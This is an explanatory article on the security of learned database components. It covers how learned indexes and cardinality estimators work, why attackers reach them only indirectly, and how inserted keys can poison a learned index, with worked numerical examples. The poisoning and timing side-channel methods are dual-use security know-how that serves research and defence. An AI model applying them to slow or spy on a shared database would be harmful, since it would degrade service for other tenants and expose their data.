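# Why attackers of learned systems face indirection: attacks through data and workloads

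## Learned systems and the ways machine-learning models are attacked

A learned system is software that uses a machine-learned model internally to run faster or use less memory, without changing the answers it gives users. Most examples come from databases. A database may use one model to predict where a record lies in memory and another to predict how many records a query will match, and its users normally see neither prediction. Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learned-Database Systems Security*, described this as a level of indirection between an attacker and the model. The attacker has to influence the model through the data and queries that any user may send, and judge the result from effects such as response time.

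Most research on attacking machine learning deals with applications whose output is the model's prediction. If the model in a spam filter misjudges a message, the harm is that the message lands in the wrong folder. In a learned system, the prediction is only a hint about where to look or how to proceed. For example, a learned index finds a record by predicting its position. If the prediction is wrong, the software searches nearby positions until it finds the record, so the user gets the same answer after a slightly longer wait.

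### Databases, keys and indexes

A database stores records, usually in tables, and includes the software that finds and changes them. An online shop might keep one table of customers and another of orders, with a row for each customer or order. A key is a value the software uses to look up a row, such as an order number. A query is a request for rows, such as every order above 100 euros from customers in Lyon. The workload is the stream of queries and updates that users send.

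Without an index, the software would have to read the table from the top to find order 48,211. An index avoids this by mapping each key to the location of its row. The most common kind is the B-tree, in which each node divides the remaining keys into ranges and directs the search to one of them. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 100 million records, where each node reduces the number of candidates by a factor of 100. The first node leaves a million candidates, the second 10,000, the third 100, and the fourth step reaches the record. Doubling the number of records barely lengthens the search, and the pattern of the keys makes almost no difference to it.

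### An index as a model of its data

Kraska and colleagues observed that a B-tree is already a model of sorts. It takes a key and returns a position, accurate to within one page of records. Any other function that does the same could replace it, even a straight line. What the function has to approximate is the cumulative distribution function, or CDF, of the keys: the share of stored keys that are no larger than a given key. Multiplying that share by the number of keys gives the key's position in sorted order:

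position = F(key) × N

Here F is the CDF and N is the number of stored keys. For example, six orders with the keys 3, 5, 6, 7, 25 and 44 are stored in six numbered slots. Four of the six keys are no larger than 7, so F(7) = 4/6, and key 7 sits in slot 4. The straight line that fits the six positions with the smallest squared error is predicted position = key/10 + 2. A learned index can store this line instead of a tree, round each prediction to the nearest slot (halves go up), and start searching there.

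| Key | CDF | True slot | Line's prediction | Search starts at | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/6 | 1 | 2.3 | 2 | one slot down |
| 5 | 2/6 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | one slot down |
| 6 | 3/6 | 3 | 2.6 | 3 | none |
| 7 | 4/6 | 4 | 2.7 | 3 | one slot up |
| 25 | 5/6 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | none |
| 44 | 6/6 | 6 | 6.4 | 6 | none |

A lookup for key 7 starts at slot 3, finds 6, moves up one slot and finds 7. A lookup for key 20 starts at slot 4, finds 7, then finds 25 in the next slot, and correctly reports that no such order exists. While building the index, the software can use the line to predict every key's slot and record the largest error, here one slot, which limits how far later searches have to go. *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020) describes this method and notes that, although the model is approximate, the range it yields always contains the right place.

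A learned index saves more work as the number of keys grows. Kraska and colleagues give the example of a million consecutive keys running from one million to two million. One multiplication and one addition locate any of them exactly, whereas a B-tree would have to descend level by level. Real keys are less evenly spaced, so the researchers' design, the recursive model index, arranges models in stages. The first model roughly predicts a key's position, and that prediction selects one of many small models that each cover a stretch of the keys. They reported lookups up to 70 percent faster than B-trees tuned for modern processors, with about a tenth of the memory. Later designs include the PGM-index, which fixes its maximum error in advance, and ALEX, which accepts new keys while it runs.

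Marcus and colleagues, including Kraska, tested three learned indexes against well-tuned conventional ones on four real datasets. The learned indexes offered better combinations of speed and size, at least for unchanging data held in memory. Marcus and colleagues also warn that artificial test data is often so regular that a learned index looks better on it than it should. This matters for security as well as fair testing, because an index that gains from regular data can lose from irregular data, which an attacker may be able to supply. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* that anyone can predict how a few extra keys will affect a B+-tree, a common variant of the B-tree, whereas the effect on a learned index depends on which keys they are.

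### Query plans and row counts

The other relevant learned component is in the query optimizer. A query specifies which rows the user wants but not how to get them. The optimizer picks an execution plan, which specifies details such as which table to read first, whether to use an index, and how to match customers with their orders. Every valid plan returns the same rows, but one may take a second and another half a minute.

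Choosing well requires a forecast of how many rows each step will produce. If Lyon has ten customers, it is faster to fetch each one's orders through the index; if it has a million, it is faster to read the whole order table once. Database researchers call the number of rows a cardinality, and the component that forecasts it a cardinality estimator. Conventional estimators keep summary statistics for each column and combine them as if the columns were independent. *Still Asking* (Leis, Gubichev and colleagues, 2025) gives a case where that assumption fails: every Accord is a Honda, so adding the make Honda to a query for Accords removes no rows. In a table of a million cars, of which 10 percent are Hondas and 2 percent are Accords, a conventional estimator would multiply the two shares and forecast 2,000 rows instead of the correct 20,000.

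The standard measure of such a miss is the Q-error:

Q-error = max(estimated rows / true rows, true rows / estimated rows)

A perfect estimate scores 1. The Accord forecast scores 10, and so would a forecast of 200,000, because Q-error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. IBM (2025) illustrates the learned estimator in its Db2 database with a forecast of 25,859 rows against a true count of 25,524, a Q-error of about 1.01. *TiCard* (2025), a proposal for correcting a database's own estimates, replaces zero counts with one to keep the ratio defined.

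In experiments first published in 2015, Leis and colleagues ran 113 queries over a film database on PostgreSQL 9.4, a widely used open-source database. Estimation errors kept roughly a tenth of the queries from finishing in any reasonable time, but most of the others ran about as fast with the optimizer's own estimates as with the true counts. A large Q-error therefore does not always mean a slow query. In *When Does q-error Predict Plan Regret?*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) tested four published learned estimators on a benchmark where their errors are large. The rank correlation between a query's Q-error and the damage to its plan was about 0.05, which is close to none. So even if an attack multiplies an estimator's Q-error a thousandfold, that figure does not show how much slower the queries became.

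Learned estimators come in two main kinds. Data-driven ones model the stored rows. Query-driven ones train on past queries, each paired with the number of rows it matched, so the workload is their training set. Both kinds have beaten conventional estimators on benchmarks, but Leis and colleagues say that industry has not widely adopted them, citing training costs, unpredictable behaviour and trouble with changing data. Tian (2025), writing from Microsoft in *Query Optimization in the Wild*, agrees and says that companies instead keep the old optimizer intact and use machine learning to adjust its settings. Microsoft's SQL Server, for instance, compares estimated with actual row counts for repeated queries and changes its assumptions about how columns are related for the next run. IBM has gone further. According to *The AI Query Optimizer Features in Db2 Version 12.1*, an article from the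 Db2 user group IDUG, Db2 automatically trains estimation models for single tables on queries that it generates itself, and uses feedback to decide on retraining.

### Attacks on models

The terms for attacks on machine-learning models come from applications whose product is the prediction itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, separates attacks on a model during training from attacks on a trained model.

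An adversarial input targets a finished model. The attacker alters an ordinary input, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model predicts wrongly. Researchers have made image classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs in this way. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds or changes training examples so that the resulting model is inaccurate in general or wrong about a few chosen inputs. The first cases in the taxonomy date from 2006 and concern software that generated signatures for computer worms. Membership inference targets the training data rather than the model. The attacker has a record and tries to learn whether it was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a particular disease, learning that someone's record was in the training set reveals that they have the disease.

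In their textbook form, these attacks are direct. The attacker feeds inputs to the model and reads its predictions, a capability Vassilev and colleagues call query access, or writes examples into the training set, sometimes with labels of the attacker's choosing. An ordinary user of a learned database can also submit queries, but they go to the database, which returns rows, not the model's predictions. The EXPLAIN command is a partial exception. As *TiCard* describes, many databases have this command, which prints the chosen plan and the estimated row counts, so a user with permission to run it can see the estimator's output.

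The taxonomy also sorts attacks by whether they harm a system's availability, the integrity of its output or privacy. A learned index follows each prediction with a search, which keeps its answers correct, and a bad row-count forecast changes the query plan but not the rows the query returns. An attacker can still slow the system down, exhaust its memory or learn something about other people's data.

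What an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and design. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption, but defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, and a grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the type of model but not its parameters. For a learned index, the white-box assumption is more realistic than it sounds. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020), in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*, the first study of poisoning against learned indexes, point out that anyone who has the keys can build a copy of the index and read its parameters. But even an attacker with a perfect copy of the model may be able to affect the original only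 by inserting rows.

### One database, two users

A hypothetical company runs a single database for many online shops. One shop is the victim, and another belongs to an attacker who has an ordinary paid account and no special privileges. All the shops keep their orders in one table and choose their own order numbers, which serve as keys. An access rule lets each account read and change only its own rows. The database uses a learned index fitted to all the shops' order numbers, and a query-driven cardinality estimator that it periodically retrains on all the shops' queries. The attacker wants to slow the victim's shop down, or to learn what it sells and what it looks up.

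The access rule applies when somebody requests a row, but it doesn't restrict what the models train on, and each model trains on everyone's data. In the table above, suppose that keys 3, 5, 6 and 7 are the victim's orders and 25 and 44 are the attacker's. A line fitted to the victim's four keys alone would, after rounding, put each in its correct slot. With the attacker's two keys included, the best line sends three of the victim's four lookups to the wrong slot first. The attacker has not read or changed any of the victim's data, and being off by one slot causes only a trivial delay, but the victim's lookups now depend on the attacker's data.

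The victim's keys also affect how quickly the attacker's lookups finish. Schuster and colleagues compare a shared model to a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs share even when they have no reason to trust one another. Through the cache, one program can pick up traces of another's activity.

Databases had a version of this problem before anyone put machine learning into them. PostgreSQL samples table columns to build statistics for its optimizer, including lists of the most common values. PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713* (2025), published in August 2025, describes a flaw in how it guarded those statistics. By defining a crafted operator, a user could read sampled values from rows that the access rules were supposed to hide. PostgreSQL rated the flaw 3.1 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in that month's releases. Two earlier fixes, for flaws with CVE numbers from 2017 and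 2019, were meant to prevent the same kind of leak.

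## What indirection consists of

*Learned Systems Security* (2022), the first version of the paper by Schuster and colleagues, divides the indirection between attacker and model into three parts. First, the attacker does not see the model's output, not even as a bare decision. Second, the attacker controls the system's inputs, which differ from the model's inputs. Third, the attacker can influence the training data but cannot write training examples or their labels. These can be called hidden predictions, translated inputs and measured labels.

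The 2025 journal version has the same sentence about indirection, but it narrows the researchers' 2022 claim that attacks on machine learning are a universal threat against learned systems. The claim now covers only learned components in databases.

### From a query to a prediction

A little notation makes the three parts easier to compare. A user submits an input x, such as a query or a new row. The system turns x into features z, the numbers that the model takes as its input. The model f makes a prediction ŷ, the system acts on it, and the user observes an outcome o, usually an answer and the time it took:

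z = φ(x, s),  ŷ = f(z),  o = g(x, ŷ, s)

Here φ is the system's procedure for producing features, and g is everything the system does with the prediction. The state s covers whatever else matters at that moment, such as stored rows, cache contents and load from other users. If the model learns from use, the system also measures the correct value y and stores the pair (z, y) as a training example.

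A direct attack skips most of this path. The attacker gives z to the model and reads ŷ, or poisons the model by writing (z, y) into the training set.

Suppose the attacker in the shared shop database asks for all orders above 100 euros placed in March. The database restricts the query to rows belonging to the attacker's account. It then encodes the query as a list of numbers, for instance which columns the query mentions and the limits on each, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The estimator forecasts 300 rows, the optimizer picks a plan, and 12 milliseconds later the attacker receives 450 rows. The database logs the features with the count of 450 as their label for the next retraining. The attacker never sees the forecast of 300. They know the label because they can count the rows they received, but they have no way to enter a different one.

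The path through the learned index is shorter, because the order number is itself the feature. Suppose the attacker adds an order with the number 8 to the six orders from before (3, 5, 6, 7, 25 and 44). The database sorts the keys and labels the new one with its position, slot 5. This also changes the labels of two other keys, since 25 moves to slot 6 and 44 to slot 7. The best-fitting line is now about 0.12 × key + 2.32, which predicts 2.7 for the victim's order 3. The search therefore starts at slot 3, two slots away from the right place. Before the insertion, it started one slot away.

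| Step | Direct attacker | Shop attacker, estimator | Shop attacker, index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x | Same as z | Writes a query | Inserts or looks up an order number |
| Features z | Chooses them | Database derives them from the query and the account | The order number itself |
| Prediction ŷ | Reads it | Hidden, unless the database permits EXPLAIN | Hidden |
| Outcome o | Same as ŷ | Rows and response time | Row and response time |
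| Training label y | Writes it | Database counts the matching rows | Database sorts the keys |

Because the system measures the labels itself, every poisoned example is true when the system records it. The attacker cannot pair a query with a false row count, as a direct poisoner could, but can choose which true examples the model learns from or make them go out of date. For example, the attacker could insert a million rows, run a query that matches them all, and delete them. The log would then hold a row count that was correct when recorded but no longer matches the table.

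### Attacks that see only the model's decision

Security researchers were studying attackers with very little access before anyone considered such attackers against learned systems. The setting most similar to hidden predictions is the decision-based, or hard-label, attack, in which the model returns only its chosen class. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) gives the example of a social media content filter, where a user learns only whether the post went through.

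Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how much an attacker can do with only the labels a model returns. Such attacks usually start from an image that the model already puts in the wrong class, and move it step by step towards the image the attacker wants to disguise. Near the boundary between the two classes, the attacker nudges the image in many random directions and notes which nudges change the label. The attacker combines these results to estimate the direction in which the model's classification shifts fastest, and uses that direction to take the next step. *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes broadly the same threat model. The attacker sees one label per query, has no access to the model's parameters, confidence scores or training data, and must succeed within a fixed number of queries.

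The attacker of a learned system sees less than a hard-label attacker, who sees the prediction ŷ itself, without the model's confidence scores. In the shop database, the attacker sees only o, and many different predictions can produce the same o. Suppose the optimizer uses the index when the forecast is below 5,000 rows and reads the whole table otherwise. Forecasts of 300 and 4,000 rows then lead to the same plan and the same response time.

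At 5,000 rows, however, the plan changes. If one plan takes 12 milliseconds and the other 400, the attacker can tell from a single measurement which side of the threshold the forecast fell on, which is nearly a hard label. If the plans take 12 and 14 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds across runs, the attacker has to average many runs. With 200 runs of each plan, the standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/200) = 1 millisecond, so the 2-millisecond gap is just about detectable. The difference between hidden predictions and hard labels therefore depends partly on how many queries the attacker can run.

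Indirection also cannot grow without limit, because a model whose output had no effect on o would be completely hidden but useless. The owner installed the model to make the system faster, so response times have to depend on its predictions somewhere.

### Attacks without any feedback

Some attackers of ordinary models get even less information than a hard label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, classified 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, partly by whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final input. They call the hardest setting "no interactive access". Their example is an attacker who writes malware to evade a victim's detector but cannot test it on that detector first.

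Attackers usually use a transfer attack. The attacker trains or downloads a surrogate model, crafts an adversarial input that fools it, and sends that input to the target, hoping it works there too. According to Suya and colleagues, success depends on how similar the two models are, at least near the relevant decision boundaries, and on how well the attack on the surrogate generalizes.

Someone attacking a learned system is in a similar position, and surrogates are useful there too. But the transfer attacker's chosen image reaches the model with little or no translation, while the shop attacker's input has to go through the database's encoding. The shop attacker can, however, get some feedback, though poor, by submitting queries all day and timing each one. A transfer attacker in the strict setting gets no feedback.

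Probing is also harder when the system keeps learning. Suya and colleagues restrict their taxonomy to attacks on finished models, and say that it does not capture targets that change over time or that someone may have poisoned. The shop's estimator is such a target. The 400 timed runs in the example above would enter the log, and after the next retraining the attacker might be measuring a different model.

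When feedback is scarce, attackers may use simple methods. Network intrusion detectors, which look for malicious traffic, are an example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that nobody designs these detectors for outsiders to query, and cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real intruder ever using a model's gradients to evade one. That work considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes to the traffic that require no queries and no knowledge of the model. The equivalent in a database would be to insert awkward keys without trying to learn about the model. An analysis of learned systems that considers only sophisticated attackers could miss such attacks.

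### Attacks that have to change a real object

Translated inputs also have a precedent in malware detection. A malware detector extracts features from a program, such as the permissions an app requests, and classifies the program by those features. Even an attacker who knows exactly which feature values the detector would classify as harmless still has to produce a working app that has them.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gave this problem its standard formulation. The problem space contains the real objects, the feature space contains the vectors that the model receives, and a feature mapping converts each object into its vector. (The paper uses z for the object and x for its features, the reverse of the notation here.) With images, an attacker can change any pixel independently, so the mapping is hardly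 an obstacle. With software, the mapping usually has no inverse and is not differentiable, so the attacker cannot simply follow a gradient back from the features to the program.

Their formulation has four constraints, and all of them have a counterpart in the shop database:

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes. A malware author may be able to add code but not safely remove it. The shop attacker can write valid queries and insert rows under one account.
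- **Preserved semantics.** The changed object has to keep its function, so malware must still do its damage. This constraint barely applies to the shop attacker, whose queries do not need to serve any purpose.
- **Plausibility.** The object should look normal to a person who inspects it. A database administrator might notice an account that runs the same strange query 200 times.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** Ordinary software may undo the change before the model sees it. If the attacker adds "above 50 euros" to a query that already says "above 100 euros", the database may drop the redundant condition.

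An attacker who satisfies these constraints may change other features too. Inserting a harmless-looking function call into an app may require importing the code that the call depends on, which adds features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features. If the attacker wants to change the features by δ, the actual change is δ + η, where η is the side effect and can help or hurt the attack. The account condition in the shop database has much the same effect. Every query the attacker writes has the attacker's account among its features, so none can have the same features as a query by the victim. The attacker has to rely on what the model learns from one account carrying over to another.

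Pierazzi and colleagues also proved two conditions for success. An attack on the real object can exist only if an attack exists in the feature space, given the constraints on the features. If the attacker also knows valid transformations that can produce any permitted change in the features exactly, an attack on the real object certainly exists. For the learned index, this second condition nearly holds for the attacker's own keys, because an attacker who wants the feature value 8 can create order 8 if that number is free. It does not hold for the estimator, because of the account condition and the encoding.

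On Android, translation gives little protection in practice against a well-informed attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps, they evaded both DREBIN, a well-known detector, and a version that other researchers had hardened against such attacks. Producing one adversarial app took minutes on average. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its training data and parameters, so the experiment tests translated inputs with the other obstacles removed. *REPLICANT* (2026) extends this approach by learning across many samples which pieces of code to transplant, instead of solving each sample separately.

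Other papers report more difficulty. *CaFA* (2025), which studies classifiers for tabular data, notes that attacks computed in the feature space often cannot exist as real records because they violate the data's integrity constraints. A row might, for instance, combine a city with a postcode from somewhere else, and a database that enforces such rules would reject it. *Tarallo* (2025) attacked detectors that watch what a program does while it runs, and found that the constraints of the problem space made the attack somewhat less effective. Part of the difficulty was that the same program does not behave identically every time, so *Tarallo* ran each sample five times and measured the share of runs that escaped detection. Databases have a similar source of variation, since φ depends on the state s as well as on x. *Phantomware* (2026) argues formally that a search for working malware variants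 is not guaranteed to succeed for every program.

The database attacker probably has an easier task than the malware author in this respect, mainly because queries and rows do not have to do anything useful. But a problem-space attack covers only one of the three parts of indirection. The attacker still aims for a wrong classification, and the formulation allows the attacker to know the model or see its output.

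### When only some of the parts are present

The three parts often occur together, but none of them implies the others, so anyone who claims that indirection protects a system should specify which parts it has.

If a database lets ordinary users run EXPLAIN, they can see its predictions. In the March example, the attacker could read the forecast of 300 rows directly and compare it with the true 450, without timing anything or averaging over 400 runs. Inputs would still pass through the encoding, and the database would still count the rows itself. The attacker would even have more information than in a hard-label attack, because an estimated row count reveals more than a class.

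The learned index removes most of the translation, as the example with order 8 showed. There the attacker sets z exactly, though without knowing ŷ. This is one reason to expect attacks on indexes to be easier to plan than attacks on optimizers. An attacker who knows the other keys can calculate on paper how a key will change a fitted line.

An attacker can sometimes also choose the labels that the system would otherwise measure. Suppose the hosting company let shops run copies of the database on their own machines, and trained a common estimator on the statistics those copies sent back. A shop could modify its copy to report any features with any row count. It would then be writing examples and labels directly, as in textbook poisoning, although it might never see the common model's predictions for anyone else.

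Some systems give the attacker less influence over training than the definition suggests. Db2 generates its estimator's training queries itself, so an attacker cannot choose them and mostly has to work through the stored rows, which determine the counts. The type of label also matters. Unlike row counts, which depend only on the data, running times also depend on how busy the machine is, so an optimizer that trains on them gives an attacker another way to change the label y.

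### Users and outsiders

So far the attacker has had an account on the system. Schuster and colleagues distinguish attackers who are users of the system from outsiders, who tamper with its environment or observe it through side channels. A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as the timing of encrypted messages on a network. In the notation, a user acts through x and observes o, whereas an outsider acts on the state s or observes traces the system leaves while computing o for someone else.

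The researchers state that outside attacks are possible wherever user attacks are. The shop database is a convenient test of this claim, and the result is mixed.

The statement is plausible for observation. Someone who can watch the connection between the victim's shop and the database sees when each request leaves and when its answer returns. Encryption hides the content of these messages but not the time between them. The attacker with an account can time only their own requests, so the outsider has a better view of the victim's timing, even without knowing which order the victim looked up.

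An attacker's influence depends on what the model learns from. An outsider who rents a virtual machine on the same physical server and keeps the server's disk busy slows the victim's queries. If the optimizer trains on running times, this also distorts its labels. The outsider cannot poison the learned index this way, because its labels are positions in sorted order and disk traffic doesn't change the order of 3, 5, 6 and 7. A user, however, can poison that index with a single row.

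The outsider could get rows into the table another way, for example by placing an order on the victim's website, which inserts a row without the customer needing a database account. The website adds another layer of translation between the customer's actions and the table. If the shop numbers its orders consecutively, the customer controls how many new keys arrive and when, but not their values. If the key were something the customer types in, such as a username, the customer would have almost as much power over the index as the attacker with a database account.

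Finally, an outsider needs some way to reach a database, and one on a closed network may not offer any. An employee with an ordinary account could still attack it. Conversely, a database that only one person uses has no hostile user, but an outsider may still be timing its network traffic. The statement is therefore reasonable as advice about which systems to examine, but too strong as a claim about what any particular outsider can do.

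### Finding where a model adds risk

Attackers may be users or outsiders. To find out what they might attack, Schuster and colleagues compare a learned system with its conventional version and look for weaknesses that the model introduced. The PostgreSQL flaw that leaked sampled values through optimizer statistics, for instance, would fall outside the scope of their work because it involved no machine learning.

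The framework covers three questions. The first is whether the model adds an information flow, so that one party's actions now affect what another party can observe. The second is whether the model makes the system less robust, so that it performs well on typical data but worse on data an adversary picks. The third is whether parties who do not trust one another share the model. Sharing turns these flaws into threats because one party can supply data that harms another.

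*Learned Systems Security* contains a survey that applies this framework to nine kinds of learned system. The same questions work for the database components described so far:

| Component | Added information flow | Lost robustness | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learned index for all shops | Every shop's keys affect the lookup times of the others | Search effort depends on the pattern of keys, which hardly matters in a B-tree | Yes |
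| One learned index per shop | None between shops | The same, but a shop can harm only itself | No |
| Query-driven estimator | Every shop's past queries affect the plans of the others | Forecasts may be far off for queries unlike those in the log | Yes |
| Data-driven estimator | Little, since conventional statistics also summarize all the rows | Depends on how the model handles unusual rows | Yes |

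The query-driven estimator adds the most to the flow between shops. Once the database trains on the workload, one shop's queries affect another shop's plans, which doesn't happen with conventional column statistics. The learned index strengthens a flow that already existed, since a B-tree also contains every shop's keys and its shape depends on them to some degree.

The entries on robustness need more caution because the conventional version is not always a solid baseline. A B-tree is, but a conventional cardinality estimator can be wrong by a factor of ten on a query for Honda Accords even when no one is attacking it. To show that a learned estimator is less robust, an attack would have to slow queries more than the conventional estimator's own errors slow the same queries.

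A filled cell in such a table is also only a suspected weakness, not yet an attack. Schuster and colleagues built working attacks on three of the weaknesses they had identified with their framework, targeting the query optimizer Bao and the indexes ALEX and PGM-index. They concluded that leakage is inherent wherever several parties share a learned component. This is hard to avoid because ŷ can depend on the victim's data if f has learned from it, and o has to depend on ŷ for the model to be of any use. What the attacker observes is therefore connected to what the victim stored. Leakage is inherent in the sense that this connection exists, but the connection may be too faint to detect through the noise, or detecting it may require more queries than the attacker can make before the model changes.

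## Inserting data before the index is built

The simplest way to influence a learned index is to have keys in the table when the database builds the index. The database trains many learned indexes in one pass, before it uses them to answer any lookups. Anyone who can insert rows before then can add to the training data, and nothing marks an attacker's keys as different from the rest.

An attacker who knows the other keys can work out in advance which new keys would do the most damage and insert them without needing to see a prediction.

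### How one key changes many labels

Poisoning methods designed for ordinary regression fail against an index, because the database sets the labels itself. In an example from Kornaropoulos and colleagues, an older attack on a set of ten keys would have chosen the training point (40, 1), meaning key 40 in position 1. But 40 would have been the largest key, so the database would have put it in position 11.

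In return, the attacker gains influence over other labels. As with order 8 in the shop database, every key larger than the new one moves up by one position, so a single insertion near the start of the table changes almost every label in the training set. In ordinary regression, adding an example does not change the labels of the others.

How much harm this does depends on how one measures the fit. Let x₁ to x_N be the keys in sorted order, so that the label of key xᵢ is i. The attacks on indexes use two measures of how badly the best line w·x + b fits:

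squared error: E = min over w, b of (1/N) × Σ (w·xᵢ + b − i)²

maximum error: E = min over w, b of max |w·xᵢ + b − i|

In both cases, the database picks the line with the smallest error, and the attacker adds up to λ keys to make that smallest error as large as possible. The line fitted earlier to the six shop orders minimized the squared error. Its slope is the covariance of keys and positions divided by the variance of the keys, and the remaining error is Var(position) − Cov² / Var(key). The maximum error has no formula this simple, so an attacker has to compute it for each candidate set of keys.

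In their work on the PGM-index, Sato and colleagues illustrate the maximum error with the seven keys 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39. The line that minimizes this error is 0.158 × key + 0.237. If the attacker inserts 33 and 34, the line becomes 0.211 × key − 0.474.

| Key | Position before | Prediction | Error | Position after | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.39 | −0.61 | 1 | −0.26 | −1.26 |
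| 15 | 2 | 2.61 | +0.61 | 2 | 2.68 | +0.68 |
| 17 | 3 | 2.92 | −0.08 | 3 | 3.11 | +0.11 |
| 21 | 4 | 3.55 | −0.45 | 4 | 3.95 | −0.05 |
| 32 | 5 | 5.29 | +0.29 | 5 | 6.26 | +1.26 |
| 33 (inserted) | | | | 6 | 6.47 | +0.47 |
| 34 (inserted) | | | | 7 | 6.68 | −0.32 |
| 37 | 6 | 6.08 | +0.08 | 8 | 7.32 | −0.68 |
| 39 | 7 | 6.39 | −0.61 | 9 | 7.74 | −1.26 |

Keys 37 and 39 have each moved up two positions. The line has to be steeper to stay near them, so it is now too high at 32 and too low at 1. The maximum error has roughly doubled, from 0.61 to 1.26.

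Finding the most damaging single key, inserting it, and then repeating the search misses the best pair here. The best single key is 16, 18, 19 or 20, each of which raises the maximum error to 0.90, and the best second key then raises it to 1.25. Inserting only 33 or only 34 gives 0.86, so a step-by-step search never starts there. But adding the other key of that pair raises the error by a further 0.41, while a second key near 15 adds only 0.35, so 33 and 34 together do slightly more damage. The difference is tiny with seven keys, but it means that an attacker who always takes the best next step may miss the worst case, and so may a defender who tests an index that way.

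### The first poisoning attack

Kornaropoulos and colleagues built the first attack on this effect, using the squared error. Refitting the line for every unused number would take far too long on a large table. They noticed that within any gap between two keys, the error always seemed to be largest at one end, so with the keys 2, 6, 7 and 12, an attacker only has to test 3, 5, 8 and 11. They also found how to update the error from one candidate to the next without rereading all the keys. Finding the best single key then takes time proportional to the number of keys, and the attack repeats this search for each additional key.

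The attack inserts poison keys only between the smallest and largest existing keys, since a database could easily spot and remove keys far outside that range. The chosen keys tend to cluster where existing keys are already dense, which sharpens the bends in the CDF and makes them harder to fit with a straight line.

The recursive model index (RMI) of Kraska and colleagues has thousands of such lines in its last stage, so the attacker must also decide how many poison keys to give each one. The attack starts with equal shares, then shifts keys between neighbouring lines as long as this raises the average error. It caps each line at two or three times the equal share so that no line receives a suspicious number. Kornaropoulos and colleagues left the first stage alone and assumed that it always picks the right line.

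Kornaropoulos and colleagues report that, on artificial data, poisoning raised the squared error of a single line by up to 100 times, that of a whole RMI by up to 300 times, and that of individual lines within an RMI by up to 3,000 times. The RMI's error rose less on real data, by 4 to 24 times on 5,300 salaries of county employees in Miami-Dade and the latitudes of about 303,000 schools. With 10 percent extra keys, the average distance between the predicted and true positions of a salary tripled.

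The tuned code behind the original RMI results was not public, so the researchers could not time the attack, and none of these figures measures delay. A squared error 300 times larger corresponds to a typical miss about 17 times larger, since 17² is roughly 300. If the index corrects a miss by scanning one slot at a time, the correction takes about 17 times as long. Many indexes instead use exponential search, which looks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on slots away until it passes the key, then repeatedly halves the range. Covering 17 times the distance takes about four more doublings and four more halvings.

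Later measurements fit this calculation. Bachfischer, Borovica-Gajic and Rubinstein (2022), in *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures*, ran the attack on 1,000 artificial keys and found that lookups in a PGM-index became up to 1.3 times slower. When Sato and colleagues tried it on an RMI with hundreds of millions of keys, 10 percent poison keys made lookups at most 1.04 times slower. They suggest this is because a few very large misses can dominate the squared error without adding much to the average search, and because the attack assumes that every line covers the same number of keys, which may not be true in a real RMI.

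### What an optimal attack looks like

The 2022 attack relied on two unproved observations: the best single key to insert always sits at the end of a gap, and repeating the single-key search gives the best set of keys. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) proved the first and refuted the second.

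Their proof for one key tracks the error as the key moves across a gap. The key's position in the order stays the same, and so do all the other labels. The error either rises all the way, falls all the way, or falls and then rises, so it is highest at one end of the gap, right next to an existing key. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had conjectured the stronger claim that the error is convex within each gap. That remains unproved, but the attack doesn't depend on it.

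Their counterexample for several keys resembles the one above. With the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the step-by-step method picks 12 and then 10, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.56. Inserting 37 and 38 instead raises it to 0.60.

A weaker rule holds for any number of keys. In an optimal attack, each poison key is next to an existing key or belongs to an unbroken run of poison keys that is. If a run stood alone in the middle of a gap, sliding it in one direction would increase the error. The exact optimum can therefore be computed for small cases, because the number of candidate sets depends on the number of keys, not the width of the gaps between them. With 50 keys and up to five poison keys, the step-by-step attack always reached at least 93 percent of the optimal error.

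For larger cases, Sato and colleagues computed a ceiling on the error an attacker could cause by making the attacker's task easier. They let the attacker insert the same key repeatedly and fixed the slope of the line before the attacker chose. With the slope fixed, the best choice is to put all the poison keys on a single existing key or on the two ends of the range, so there are few options to check. Across 3,000 test cases with 1,000 keys each, the ceiling was on average 3 percent above the error that the older step-by-step attack achieved, and never more than 25 percent above. That attack was therefore close to the best possible, at least for one line and this measure of error.

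In timing tests on a single line fitted to 1,000 keys, 20 percent poison keys made lookups up to 1.6 times slower, while the same number of random keys barely changed lookup times. As few as 4 percent poison keys could multiply the squared error by ten. The slowdown can be proportionally smaller in a complete index, because a lookup also spends time choosing the right line and fetching data from memory.

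### An index that limits its own errors

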